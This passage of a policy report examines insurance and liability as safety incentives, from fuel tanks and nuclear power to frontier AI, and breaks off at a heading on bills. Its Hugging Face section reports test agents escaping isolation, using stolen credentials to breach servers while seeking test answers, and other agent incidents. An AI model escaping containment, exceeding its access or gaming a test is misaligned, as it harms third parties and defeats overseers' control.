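Steel tanks under filling stations rust, and the fuel that leaks out can contaminate drinking water. In the early to mid-1990s a typical cleanup cost $60,000 to $100,000, and a large one could cost more than a small station's future profits were worth. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) found that fines gave small firms too little reason to prevent leaks, because the firms could declare bankruptcy instead of paying.

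Under federal rules issued in 1988, tank owners had to show that they could pay for cleanup and for damage to others. They could buy private insurance with at least $1 million of cover per accident or join a state fund that offered similar protection. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up such funds. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its age or condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the remaining cost. By the mid-1990s claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund going, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to insure privately.

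*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) describes private insurers looking much more closely at the tanks. In 1997 three insurers charged between $825 and $1,350 a year for a station with three new fibreglass tanks. For a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975, one charged $3,800, another $5,610, and the third refused to sell cover. At a large insurer's 2004 prices, an owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner. Doing so cost roughly $2,700, mostly in interest, so the owner would save money overall.

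The table shows how leaks changed. The rates are based on all sites that had working tanks at any time since 1986, including those that later closed.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites per year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites per year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

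Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against rust or close them. But Michigan's rate dropped more than Illinois's did, and the difference was 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that Michigan had 3,000 to 4,000 fewer leaks over eight years than it would have had otherwise. At $125,000 per cleanup, that saved about $400 million.

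About half of the extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open. These stations had 16% fewer tanks in service after the change, while similar stations in Illinois had almost as many as before. The other half came from leak-prone stations closing faster in Michigan. Overall, the two states lost a similar share of stations. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites in operation fell from 90% to 34% in Michigan and from 88% to 31% in Illinois. Private insurance in Michigan therefore mainly changed which stations closed, whereas the compulsory bond in Texas made more drillers leave the industry.

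Yin and colleagues doubt that owners left leaks unreported to avoid the 10% to 20% premium increase that now followed a leak. Anyone who failed to report a suspected leak faced a penalty of $11,000 a day, inspectors visited 30% to 40% of sites each year in both Michigan and Illinois, and buyers usually tested the soil before buying a station. A bigger concern is that Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so the 1998 deadline may have forced more repairs there than elsewhere. The comparison also includes only one state that changed its system, and Yin and colleagues recommend repeating the study in the nine others that closed their funds between 1996 and 2007.

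Stations had insurance both before and after the change, so the study compares two kinds of insurance. It is good evidence that insurance priced by risk prevents more leaks than insurance at a flat price, but it does not show that insurance priced by risk led to fewer leaks than no insurance would have.

### Pollution insurance in China

China has no national law that makes polluters buy insurance, according to Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025), a legal guide. Instead, it has run pilot schemes for high-risk industries, and local governments subsidise the premiums. Several studies have used these schemes to test whether insurance makes firms more careful, and their results conflict.

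*New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) used differences in when places adopted the policies and found that firms put less effort into treating water pollution after adoption. The effect was weaker where regulators supervised firms strictly and among firms with strong environmental awareness. By contrast, *Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance of Health Risk and Corporate Environmental Performance* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that insurance improved firms' environmental performance by making it easier for them to raise money.

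Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, studied Shenzhen, which required electroplating and circuit board manufacturers to buy pollution liability insurance. They compared these firms with other industries in the city and with a neighbouring city that had no such rule. Environmental violations fell by 0.48 per firm per year, or 72%, although only about half the firms bought the insurance. Within the two industries, however, insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones, and Cassidy and colleagues think moral hazard was the more likely reason.

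These two results are consistent if firms expected their future premiums to depend on their record. That would have given even firms that had not yet bought cover a reason to avoid violations, while firms that already had cover had less to lose from an accident. The expected premiums seem to have had the larger effect, since the difference between insured and uninsured firms was only about a fifth as large as the overall fall.

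Differences in pricing might also explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Where a local government pays a share of every premium, a careful firm receives only part of the saving from its lower risk, so the subsidy weakens its incentive to reduce risk. The studies also used different measures. Chen and colleagues found that firms treated less of their waste water, while Cassidy and colleagues counted violations of legal limits, and a firm could treat less waste water without exceeding those limits. No one seems to have tested these explanations against each other.

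Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, offers another explanation in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He argues that insurance can make frequent, minor pollution worse but tends to reduce catastrophic pollution. For the first effect, he cites Chen and colleagues and a 2023 study by Beibei Shi and colleagues, in which he sees at most a weak improvement. He counts the fuel tank leaks as catastrophic pollution, but they cost $125,000 on average and happened more than a thousand times a year in Michigan alone. Elsewhere he defines a catastrophe as a rare accident that costs more than $100 million. The tanks are therefore better evidence that insurance works when insurers can see and price the risk than that it works for catastrophes.

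### What cyber insurers were supposed to do

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Many of those people sued, and insurers began selling cover for the legal costs. Later policies also covered ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) compares what officials hoped this market would do with what happened.

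In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The idea was that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could also revise their terms every year, much faster than a government could change its regulations.

The market grew, but most insurers never learned to price security. They send customers a long questionnaire instead of testing their computers. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers then set the premium by the company's revenue and industry. A company that spends more on security therefore pays about the same premium as before, like the invented developer whose insurer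 cannot see its safety measure.

Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, give several reasons for this failure. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had incomplete data. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led to large premium increases. Some insurers may avoid collecting detailed reports on an attack, because people suing their customer could obtain them.

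Companies depend on the same few operating systems and cloud providers, so a flaw in one could also force a cyber insurer to pay many customers at once. Many insurers therefore exclude attacks by foreign states and limit how much cover they sell.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave the same way and think only regulation in advance will change much. They want governments to start requiring audits, tests and reports of harm now. For cyber attacks, the government did not pass a law to collect incident reports itself until 2022, ten years after the meeting of experts.

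Their article is a history of the market and does not compare attacks on insured companies and similar uninsured ones, so it cannot rule out that insurance made companies somewhat safer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* links insurers' nervousness about cyber attacks in the 2010s to the spread of multi-factor authentication. An insurer does not need to know exactly how much a protection reduces the risk to refuse to cover companies that lack it. Trout suggests that AI insurers could do the same, for example by insisting on defences against malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads.

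Trout also argues that crude pricing is useful. A premium based on a company's size and industry may not make the company more careful, but it makes risky business more expensive, as with the hypothetical developer that gave up a $700 million product because of its premium. If competition leads AI companies to release products too quickly, as Trout believes, slowing them down a little could be worthwhile even if they take no more care.

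### Insurers that specialise, and insurers owned by their customers

Cyber insurers may be a poor guide to what a more specialised insurer could do. Trout finds that most of the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. Members share the cost of each other's accidents, so they have a reason to watch each other, and they know the business. Even people who doubt that insurers make good regulators accept that an insurer serving only one industry can reduce losses. The insurers of American nuclear plants, for example, employ engineers who inspect the plants.

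American car insurers have also improved safety. They paid for a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and they lobbied the government to make airbags mandatory. In a recent American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30% safer. These drivers were already safer than average, so a compulsory scheme might achieve less.

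Competition can discourage this work. An insurer that teaches a customer to be safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less because it did not pay for the training. A mutual that covers a whole industry does not have this problem. Consistent with this, Swiss building insurers with a monopoly invested more in preventing losses.

However, an insurer can reduce what it pays out by preventing accidents or by helping customers avoid liability for them. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims, for instance, have concentrated on teaching them how not to get sued. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves less room for legal manoeuvring. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by what is normal in its industry. A mutual covering every AI developer might then save money by keeping the normal level of care low, for example by not paying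 for research that would raise it.

The evidence for mutuals comes mostly from individual cases, and companies that form one may already be unusually worried about accidents. The reasons mutuals should work are convincing, but it is unclear how much of their success a government could reproduce by forcing reluctant competitors to join one.

### What AI insurers could see and price

These cases suggest that insurers reduce harm most reliably when they have records of past losses, can check their customers' precautions, face risks that change slowly and do not have to pay everyone at once. Fuel tanks met all four conditions, and AI meets none of them well.

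| What insurers need | Fuel tanks | Cyber attacks | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of losses | Owners had to report every leak | Many attacks go unreported | Few reports, most of them voluntary |
| Precautions they can check | Age and material of the tank | Answers to a questionnaire | Little agreement on which precautions work |
| Risks that change slowly | Rust takes years | Attackers change their methods | Models change quickly |
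| Separate losses | A leak affects one site and its neighbours | Customers share software and cloud providers | Many companies use the same few models |

Loss data will probably improve first. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), also by Schwarcz and Wolff, describes a California law, S.B. 53, that requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. These reports could help insurers compare developers, but they cannot provide loss data on catastrophes that have not happened. Insurers would have to estimate those risks by studying how an accident might happen, as they already do for terrorism. Trout finds that insurers put much more work into this when one policy exposes them to a large loss. They are also better at pricing known dangers than at anticipating new ones. The attacks of September 11, 2001, and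 the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic both caught them unprepared.

Insurers can already check some precautions. In an IBM survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, 13% of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems. An insurer could require such controls, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. The controls might prevent data theft, but they would do little about a model that causes harm while authorised staff are using it. To check for that risk, an insurer would have to judge how well a developer tests its models, and Schwarcz and Wolff note that most insurers lack the expertise.

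Insurance looks more promising for narrow uses of AI. An insurer of a model that screens job applications could give it thousands of invented ones, measure how often it treats equally qualified people differently, and set the premium accordingly. Claims would be frequent and small, so the insurer could correct its prices over time. Some insurers have guaranteed the performance of AI products in this way for years. Their experience is a poor guide to insuring against a disaster at a frontier AI developer, which might happen once or never.

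Many insurers have responded to the uncertainty by refusing to cover AI at all. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage involving AI from corporate policies, and describes this as "regulating by withdrawal". The exclusions probably restrain companies with a lot to lose the most, because they may not want to use AI without cover. A company that is nearly judgment-proof has little use for liability insurance and can carry on without it.

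If a government required insurance before insurers could judge AI risks, it would matter whether the insurer or the developer paid first. Suppose the invented developer causes $20 billion of harm instead of $100 billion. Without insurance, it would lose everything it has. If its $30 billion policy paid from the first dollar, it would lose nothing, and at a flat price it would have no financial reason to prevent accidents of that size. If the law instead made the insurer pay only after the developer's own money ran out, the developer would keep nearly all its reason to be careful, and victims of a larger accident could still collect up to $30 billion more. The developer would also have to keep its assets within reach of the courts, so the law would need an asset requirement as well as an insurance requirement.

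## Nuclear power's compulsory insurance and capped liability

Owners of American nuclear plants must insure against harm to the public and help pay for accidents at each other's plants. In return, federal law caps what they owe. Congress set up this arrangement in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and several writers on AI want to copy it because it covers accidents that are rare but enormous. The Act helped get reactors built, and people received money quickly after the country's worst nuclear accident. Its effect on safety is harder to establish, because federal regulators have supervised the plants throughout.

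### Why insurers and reactor builders held back

In 1954 Congress let private companies possess and use nuclear fuel, but they could not get enough insurance to do so comfortably. Insurers had only a few reactors to spread the risk over and no record of past losses. By pooling their money they could offer $60 million per plant (more than $500 million in 2019 prices), but a serious accident could have cost far more. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues write in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that power companies and equipment suppliers expected to stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability.

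These companies' reluctance is believable, even though they had an obvious interest in claiming it. In Shavell's model, a company with few assets goes ahead with a dangerous project because it has little to lose. But General Electric, which testified on the bill, had a large business outside reactors, and a single accident could have cost it much of that business. Unlimited liability therefore seems to have discouraged the companies that could pay the most in damages.

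Congress required each plant's owner to buy $60 million of insurance and promised that the government would pay the next $500 million of damages. It capped total liability for one accident at the sum of the two, $560 million.

### Who would pay today

The amount of coverage has grown, and reactor owners have largely replaced the government in funding it. The figures below apply to reactors of at least 100 megawatts and come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

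| Source of money, in order of use | Amount per accident | How owners pay |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own insurance | $500 million | A yearly premium, about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor |
| A pool of all 95 large reactors | About $15 billion | Up to $158 million per reactor after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million a year |
| A 5% surcharge on the pool | About $750 million | Up to $7.9 million per reactor after an accident |
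| Congress | Undecided | The law names no source of funds |

The industry's liability is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to consider relief above that amount but has not committed to paying it. Collecting the whole pool would take more than six years because of the yearly limit, so some victims of a very large accident might have to wait.

Congress created the pool in 1975. By 1982 there were enough reactors that the pool and private insurance together exceeded $560 million, so the government's promise to pay effectively ended for large reactors. Smaller reactors still have the 1957 cap of $560 million, and the government covers whatever their insurance does not. Unlike the Texas drilling bonds, the pool payments rise with inflation every five years, but the pool shrinks when owners close reactors and leave it.

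The pool also depends on owners being able to pay. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that the companies they examined could afford $20 million to $50 million a year per reactor. Limited liability companies own some plants, and every licensed owner owes these payments, according to *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. But a parent company would not normally have to pay for a limited liability company that had little money. If owners defaulted after an accident, the insurers would advance up to $30 million, little more than one year's payment for one reactor.

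The scheme also channels liability to the plant's operator. Owners must accept all liability for the damages that courts award to the public, and the site's insurance covers anyone else who contributed to the accident, apart from the federal government. If a faulty valve causes a radiation release, victims draw on the same money whether they sue the plant or the valve's maker. Without this rule, every supplier would want its own policy. Insurers would then offer each plant less coverage, because one accident could trigger many policies.

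After a severe release, the operator and its suppliers also give up most of their legal defences. Victims then need to prove only that radiation from the plant injured them and how much they lost, which amounts to strict liability. But channelling liability to the operator gives a valve's maker less reason to fear an accident, so the operator has to insist on good parts when it buys them.

### How the cap and the cover work together

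A liability cap frees companies in advance from paying for part of the harm they cause, much as limited liability and bankruptcy do afterwards. Compulsory insurance instead makes companies pay for harm that they could otherwise have left to the victims. The combined effect depends on the size of the cap and on how well the insurer can observe the company's risks.

The invented AI developer has $20 billion of assets and could spend $400 million on a measure that would halve its 2% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. If the law caps its liability at $30 billion and makes it insure the full amount, its own assets are safe, and the measure's only financial benefit is a lower premium. An insurer that can see the measure would charge $300 million less, which is less than the measure costs, so the developer would not adopt it. With the same insurance and no cap, the measure would be worth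 $491 million to the developer, because it could still lose its own assets.

If the cap and the required cover are both $50 billion, the measure saves $500 million in premiums, so the developer adopts it. But if the insurer cannot see the measure, the developer saves nothing by adopting it, however high the cap. When insurance covers all liability up to the cap, the developer's care therefore depends entirely on the insurer.

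The nuclear pool gives an owner less reason to be careful than the pool's size suggests. If a company with one reactor caused $16.3 billion of harm, it would pay at most about $166 million into the pool, roughly 1% of the total. Owners that had done nothing wrong would pay the same for each of their reactors. But the careless company would also lose its own plant, which could cost it much more.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

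Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy that protects the industry from the full cost of a major accident and distorts energy markets. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office defined the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the cap, which was then about $10 billion. It estimated that the subsidy was probably worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

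For the hypothetical developer with a $50 billion cap, the subsidy would be $500 million a year even after it adopted the measure. It would launch any product worth more than $900 million a year, although the cost to society is $1.4 billion a year. The cap distorts the activity level even though the developer takes the right amount of care.

The nuclear subsidy is smaller if accidents are as rare as regulators believe. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the plants' own estimates of the off-site economic damage from their worst accidents, which ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion. At the top of that range, about $40 billion would exceed the cap. If such an accident happened once in 100,000 years of a reactor's operation, the damage above the cap would average $400,000 a year per reactor, or $4 million if it happened once in 10,000 years. An insurer would probably charge more than the average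 loss, because it could not be sure of the odds.

If the low estimates are right, the cap also does little to reduce operators' care, because the $400,000 a year of harm it excuses would not justify an expensive precaution even if operators were liable for it. The estimates are least reliable for unforeseen accidents, which are the most likely to exceed the cap.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the scheme, points out that owners can buy far more insurance for their own plants and lost business than the industry says is available for harm to third parties. This suggests that insurers could cover more of the public's losses, although damage on one site is easier for them to estimate and limit.

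### Inspections, premiums and pressure from other owners

American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies, writes all the nuclear liability policies in the United States. It can raise a plant's premium based on its engineers' inspections. Trout (2025) reports that the ratings from these inspections broadly agree with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a confidential industry safety index.

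He also cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years. A well-known government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 analysis of actual events found that the insurers had been closer to the truth. This suggests that insurers can judge the risk of rare accidents well, though core damage does not always harm the public.

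The premiums are probably too small to change operators' behavior much. A reactor's size and location usually affect the premium most, and an operator cannot change either once the plant is built. At a site with one reactor, even a 50% surcharge would cost about $550,000 a year. Insurers put about three-quarters of each premium in a reserve and return part of it ten years later. They base the refund on the whole industry's claims, so a plant gets little reward for its own good record. Inspections may help more, because inspectors find problems and tell the operator about them.

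The pool gives owners a reason to watch each other, since each could owe up to $166 million per reactor for someone else's mistake. They do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. A mutual that insures the owners' property requires its members to join the institute. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites a case in which one company ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

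That is much stronger pressure than a premium, but the pool probably did not produce it. The pool dates from 1975, and the industry founded the institute only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout's explanation also includes the public trust that all plants share and the constant threat of regulation.

The NRC may matter more than any of these. It licenses every reactor, and it ordered safety changes after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Fukushima disaster. Every American reactor operates under both the NRC and the cap, so there is no comparison like the one between fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois. The rules may also change soon, because the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

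### What victims received after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the only major American accident that has tested the scheme. The insurers had $140 million available and opened a claims office within 24 hours of the governor advising pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced money for food and lodging, and some families returned what they had not spent. The insurers also compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

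The insurers paid about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims never reached the pool, and none have since.

Cleaning up the damaged reactor took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and expenses. A plant owner therefore had a strong reason to prevent such an accident even if it did not care about harm to its neighbours. The NRC later required owners to hold at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up their own sites, because it feared that some could not pay for this work.

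### An operator without a cap at Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to radioactive releases from three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion. Japanese law set no limit on the liability of the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, but required it to have only about $1.1 billion of cover. The company could not pay for the disaster, and the government had to intervene.

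Unlimited liability did not make Tokyo Electric bear the whole cost. The company could lose no more than it had, and the government could hardly let the supplier of Tokyo's electricity collapse. A company that expects a rescue has even less to lose. An explicit cap may therefore reduce a company's liability by less than it appears to, if the cap is higher than the amount the company could have paid.

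The American limits would not have covered the damage either. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion, while media reports it cites put the damage to the Japanese public at more than $90 billion. The American scheme would still have provided far more than Japan's compulsory cover did, and owners would have known their share in advance.

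### Trout's plan for AI developers

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a similar bargain for frontier AI developers. It would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as biological weapons) or the target (such as a power grid). Ordinary liability rules would still cover smaller harms.

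Developers would be strictly liable for these events, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap the damages and require developers to insure against them. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent such accidents most cheaply, especially as models act with less human direction. Exclusive liability would also reduce lawsuits and let insurers commit more money to each developer, as it does for reactors.

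He accepts that a cap might appear to create moral hazard, but replies that a developer's assets already limit what it pays, so a cap well above those assets, with compulsory insurance, would make it pay more than it does now. The example of the invented developer supports this, provided that the insurer can see the developer's precautions. He also expects that raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making anyone more careful. That is plausible for a precaution like the one in the example, which a developer would take with only $40 billion at stake, but he gives no evidence for the $200 billion figure.

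He also argues that insurance could restrain overconfident developers, even those with enough money to pay for any disaster. The companies that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. Insurance would replace their own guess about the risk with a price they have to pay now, and insurers tend to charge extra when they are uncertain.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also recommends layered insurance for AI like that used for nuclear power, with the government paying for losses above what private companies cover. In exchange, the government could demand better security and more openness. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes, however, that the fee for the US government's early nuclear guarantee depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

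### Reactors and AI models

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civilian power plants are the relevant comparison for AI, in response to critics who object that nuclear weapons have physical constraints and central control that AI lacks. This answers the objection about weapons, but power plants also have physical constraints that software lacks.

The nuclear pool works because 95 reactors can share a loss. Five AI developers would each have to contribute $3 billion to match its $15 billion. To match a $200 billion cap, each would have to contribute $40 billion, twice what the hypothetical developer owns. Some proposals would make AI companies share liability for each other's disasters. A few competitors could not spread a loss as widely as the reactor owners can, but they could watch each other more easily.

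Private insurance would not fill the gap. ANI's $500 million policy is about 3% of the total coverage for a nuclear accident and, after inflation, no larger than the policies of 1957. Nuclear insurers have had almost seventy years to study the risk and still leave plant owners with nearly all of the liability for a catastrophe.

A company also needs a licence to run a reactor, and the NRC can refuse one to an owner without cover. Training a frontier model in the United States takes no licence, so a law would need another way to decide who must insure and to stop those who don't. Trout suggests using the amount of computing power that goes into training. A regulator could measure this at a large data centre, but it is a rough guide to a model's danger.

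A reactor also stays in one place, so the insurance covers a named site and a federal court in the district where the accident happened hears the claims. Even so, proving that radiation caused an illness has been difficult and expensive. Excluding Three Mile Island and one other large settlement, nuclear insurers have spent nearly $15 on expenses for every dollar they paid to claimants.

An AI developer's model might run in many countries at once. Thieves could copy it, or the developer might publish it for anyone to download and alter. If a criminal used a model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital would have to show which model he used, and perhaps that he could not have stolen them without it. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but not causation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also warns of disputes over what counts as an insured AI incident.

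Exclusive liability would also work differently for AI. The American nuclear scheme puts the cost of an accident on the reactor's operator and protects its designer. Trout would put the cost on the AI developer. A developer that runs its model on its own computers resembles both the operator and the designer, but once other people can download the model, it is more like the designer. Making the developer alone liable would then protect the people running the model, who might be able to prevent some accidents more cheaply.

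A reactor owner also has more to lose from its own accident. A meltdown leaves it with a wrecked plant and a cleanup that can cost more than the public's claims, and the liability cap limits neither loss. An AI disaster might leave the developer's data centres and model intact. Having to pay damages would then be a larger part of its reason to be careful, so a cap that was too low could do more harm than it does in nuclear power.

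## Liability law for AI developers and the bills that would change it

No US federal law settles in advance who pays for harm caused by AI, as one does for reactor accidents. Victims rely mostly on general state law about accidents and defective products, and courts have decided few cases about AI. If victims rarely win, a frontier AI developer has little reason to fear a lawsuit, however much money it has. Legislators have proposed some bills that would make developers harder to sue and others that would make it easier, but Congress has not passed any of them.

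### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to steal a hospital's records, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, and so caused the theft. The developer can answer that it had no dealings with the hospital, that the thief is to blame, and that he could have used another model. Courts also have few settled norms for testing models by which to judge the developer's care. Even if the hospital wins on all these points, many states don't award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

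Under product liability law, a company that sells a defective product owes damages to the people it injures even if it was careful. But in many states, someone who claims a product's design was dangerous has to show that the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, which comes close to proving negligence. The victim of an AI system would need an expert to explain which safeguard the developer left out and how much less useful the model would have been with it. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

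Courts have also not settled whether software counts as a product. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of product liability law defines a product as "tangible personal property", which fits physical goods better than software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in early 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The state of Florida's suit against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, which includes counts of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, may produce another ruling (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*).

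Courts will often have to divide the blame between the developer and whoever was using the model. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) or on how careful their makers must be. In many states, each defendant who shares responsibility can owe the victim's full medical bills and lost earnings, so a solvent defendant may have to pay a bankrupt one's share. A developer whose customers are small firms could therefore end up paying for their mistakes as well as its own.

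Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that someone else was also at fault.

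### How doubtful proof weakens care

Shavell's model assumes that victims always win. If they win only some of the time, the expected cost to the developer is lower still. Let *q* be the chance that the victims of an accident win. A developer that is neutral towards risk then faces a cost of

*x + p(x)·q·min(y, h)*

where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *y* the developer's assets and *h* the harm. Under strict liability, the invented developer's $400 million safety measure saves it $200 million a year in expected damages if victims always win. If they win one time in four, it saves only $50 million.

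A company with $200 billion could pay for the whole disaster, but with *q* at one in four the measure would save it only $250 million a year, so it would also refuse. No developer, however rich, would find the measure worthwhile unless victims had at least a 40% chance of winning. Asset requirements and compulsory insurance would therefore achieve little while claims against developers usually failed. Courts could make up for the failed claims by awarding more than the harm when victims won, but only if the developer could pay.

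### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most prominent test of the law so far concerns a July 2026 incident that involved no outside user. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test of experimental models when its agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to the test.

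By early August, 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI telling it to preserve its records of the intrusion, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" gets into a computer system without permission. The knowledge requirement may be a serious obstacle. The new California statute stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it does not clearly attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI, which says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

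California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November and relied on other laws to avoid this difficulty. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition, mainly on the ground that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices, and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state does not need to show that Hugging Face lost a particular sum.

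Much of the complaint is about foreseeability. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. The state says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If every major lab has identified the problem, the attack was easier to foresee, but it is also harder to argue that OpenAI fell below industry standards.

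The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly, surrender profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, and $5 billion if the court instead counted a million misled customers. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting each of its misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants as a violation.

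The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. California used the same theory against lead paint makers, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioid painkillers in 2021. Those cases concerned products that many people had in their homes or had taken. In this case, the state must persuade a court that the risk of future escapes already interferes with the public's rights.

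The case is still at an early stage, with no reported ruling by early December. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. Because OpenAI ran the models itself, a ruling would do little to clarify how to divide blame between a developer and its customers.

A court order requiring OpenAI to change its testing practices could matter more than damages. In Shavell's model, a judgment-proof party ignores damages it cannot pay, but it would still have to follow an order to install better monitoring, because the order applies before any disaster happens. However, the court would have to decide which precautions OpenAI needs, and judges know less about containing AI agents than OpenAI does.

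Four nonprofits asked for a broader order on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. It lists other incidents, such as an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs under this law have to show that they lost money or property themselves, so this suit could fail before a court considers whether the companies were careless.

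### Bills that would shield developers

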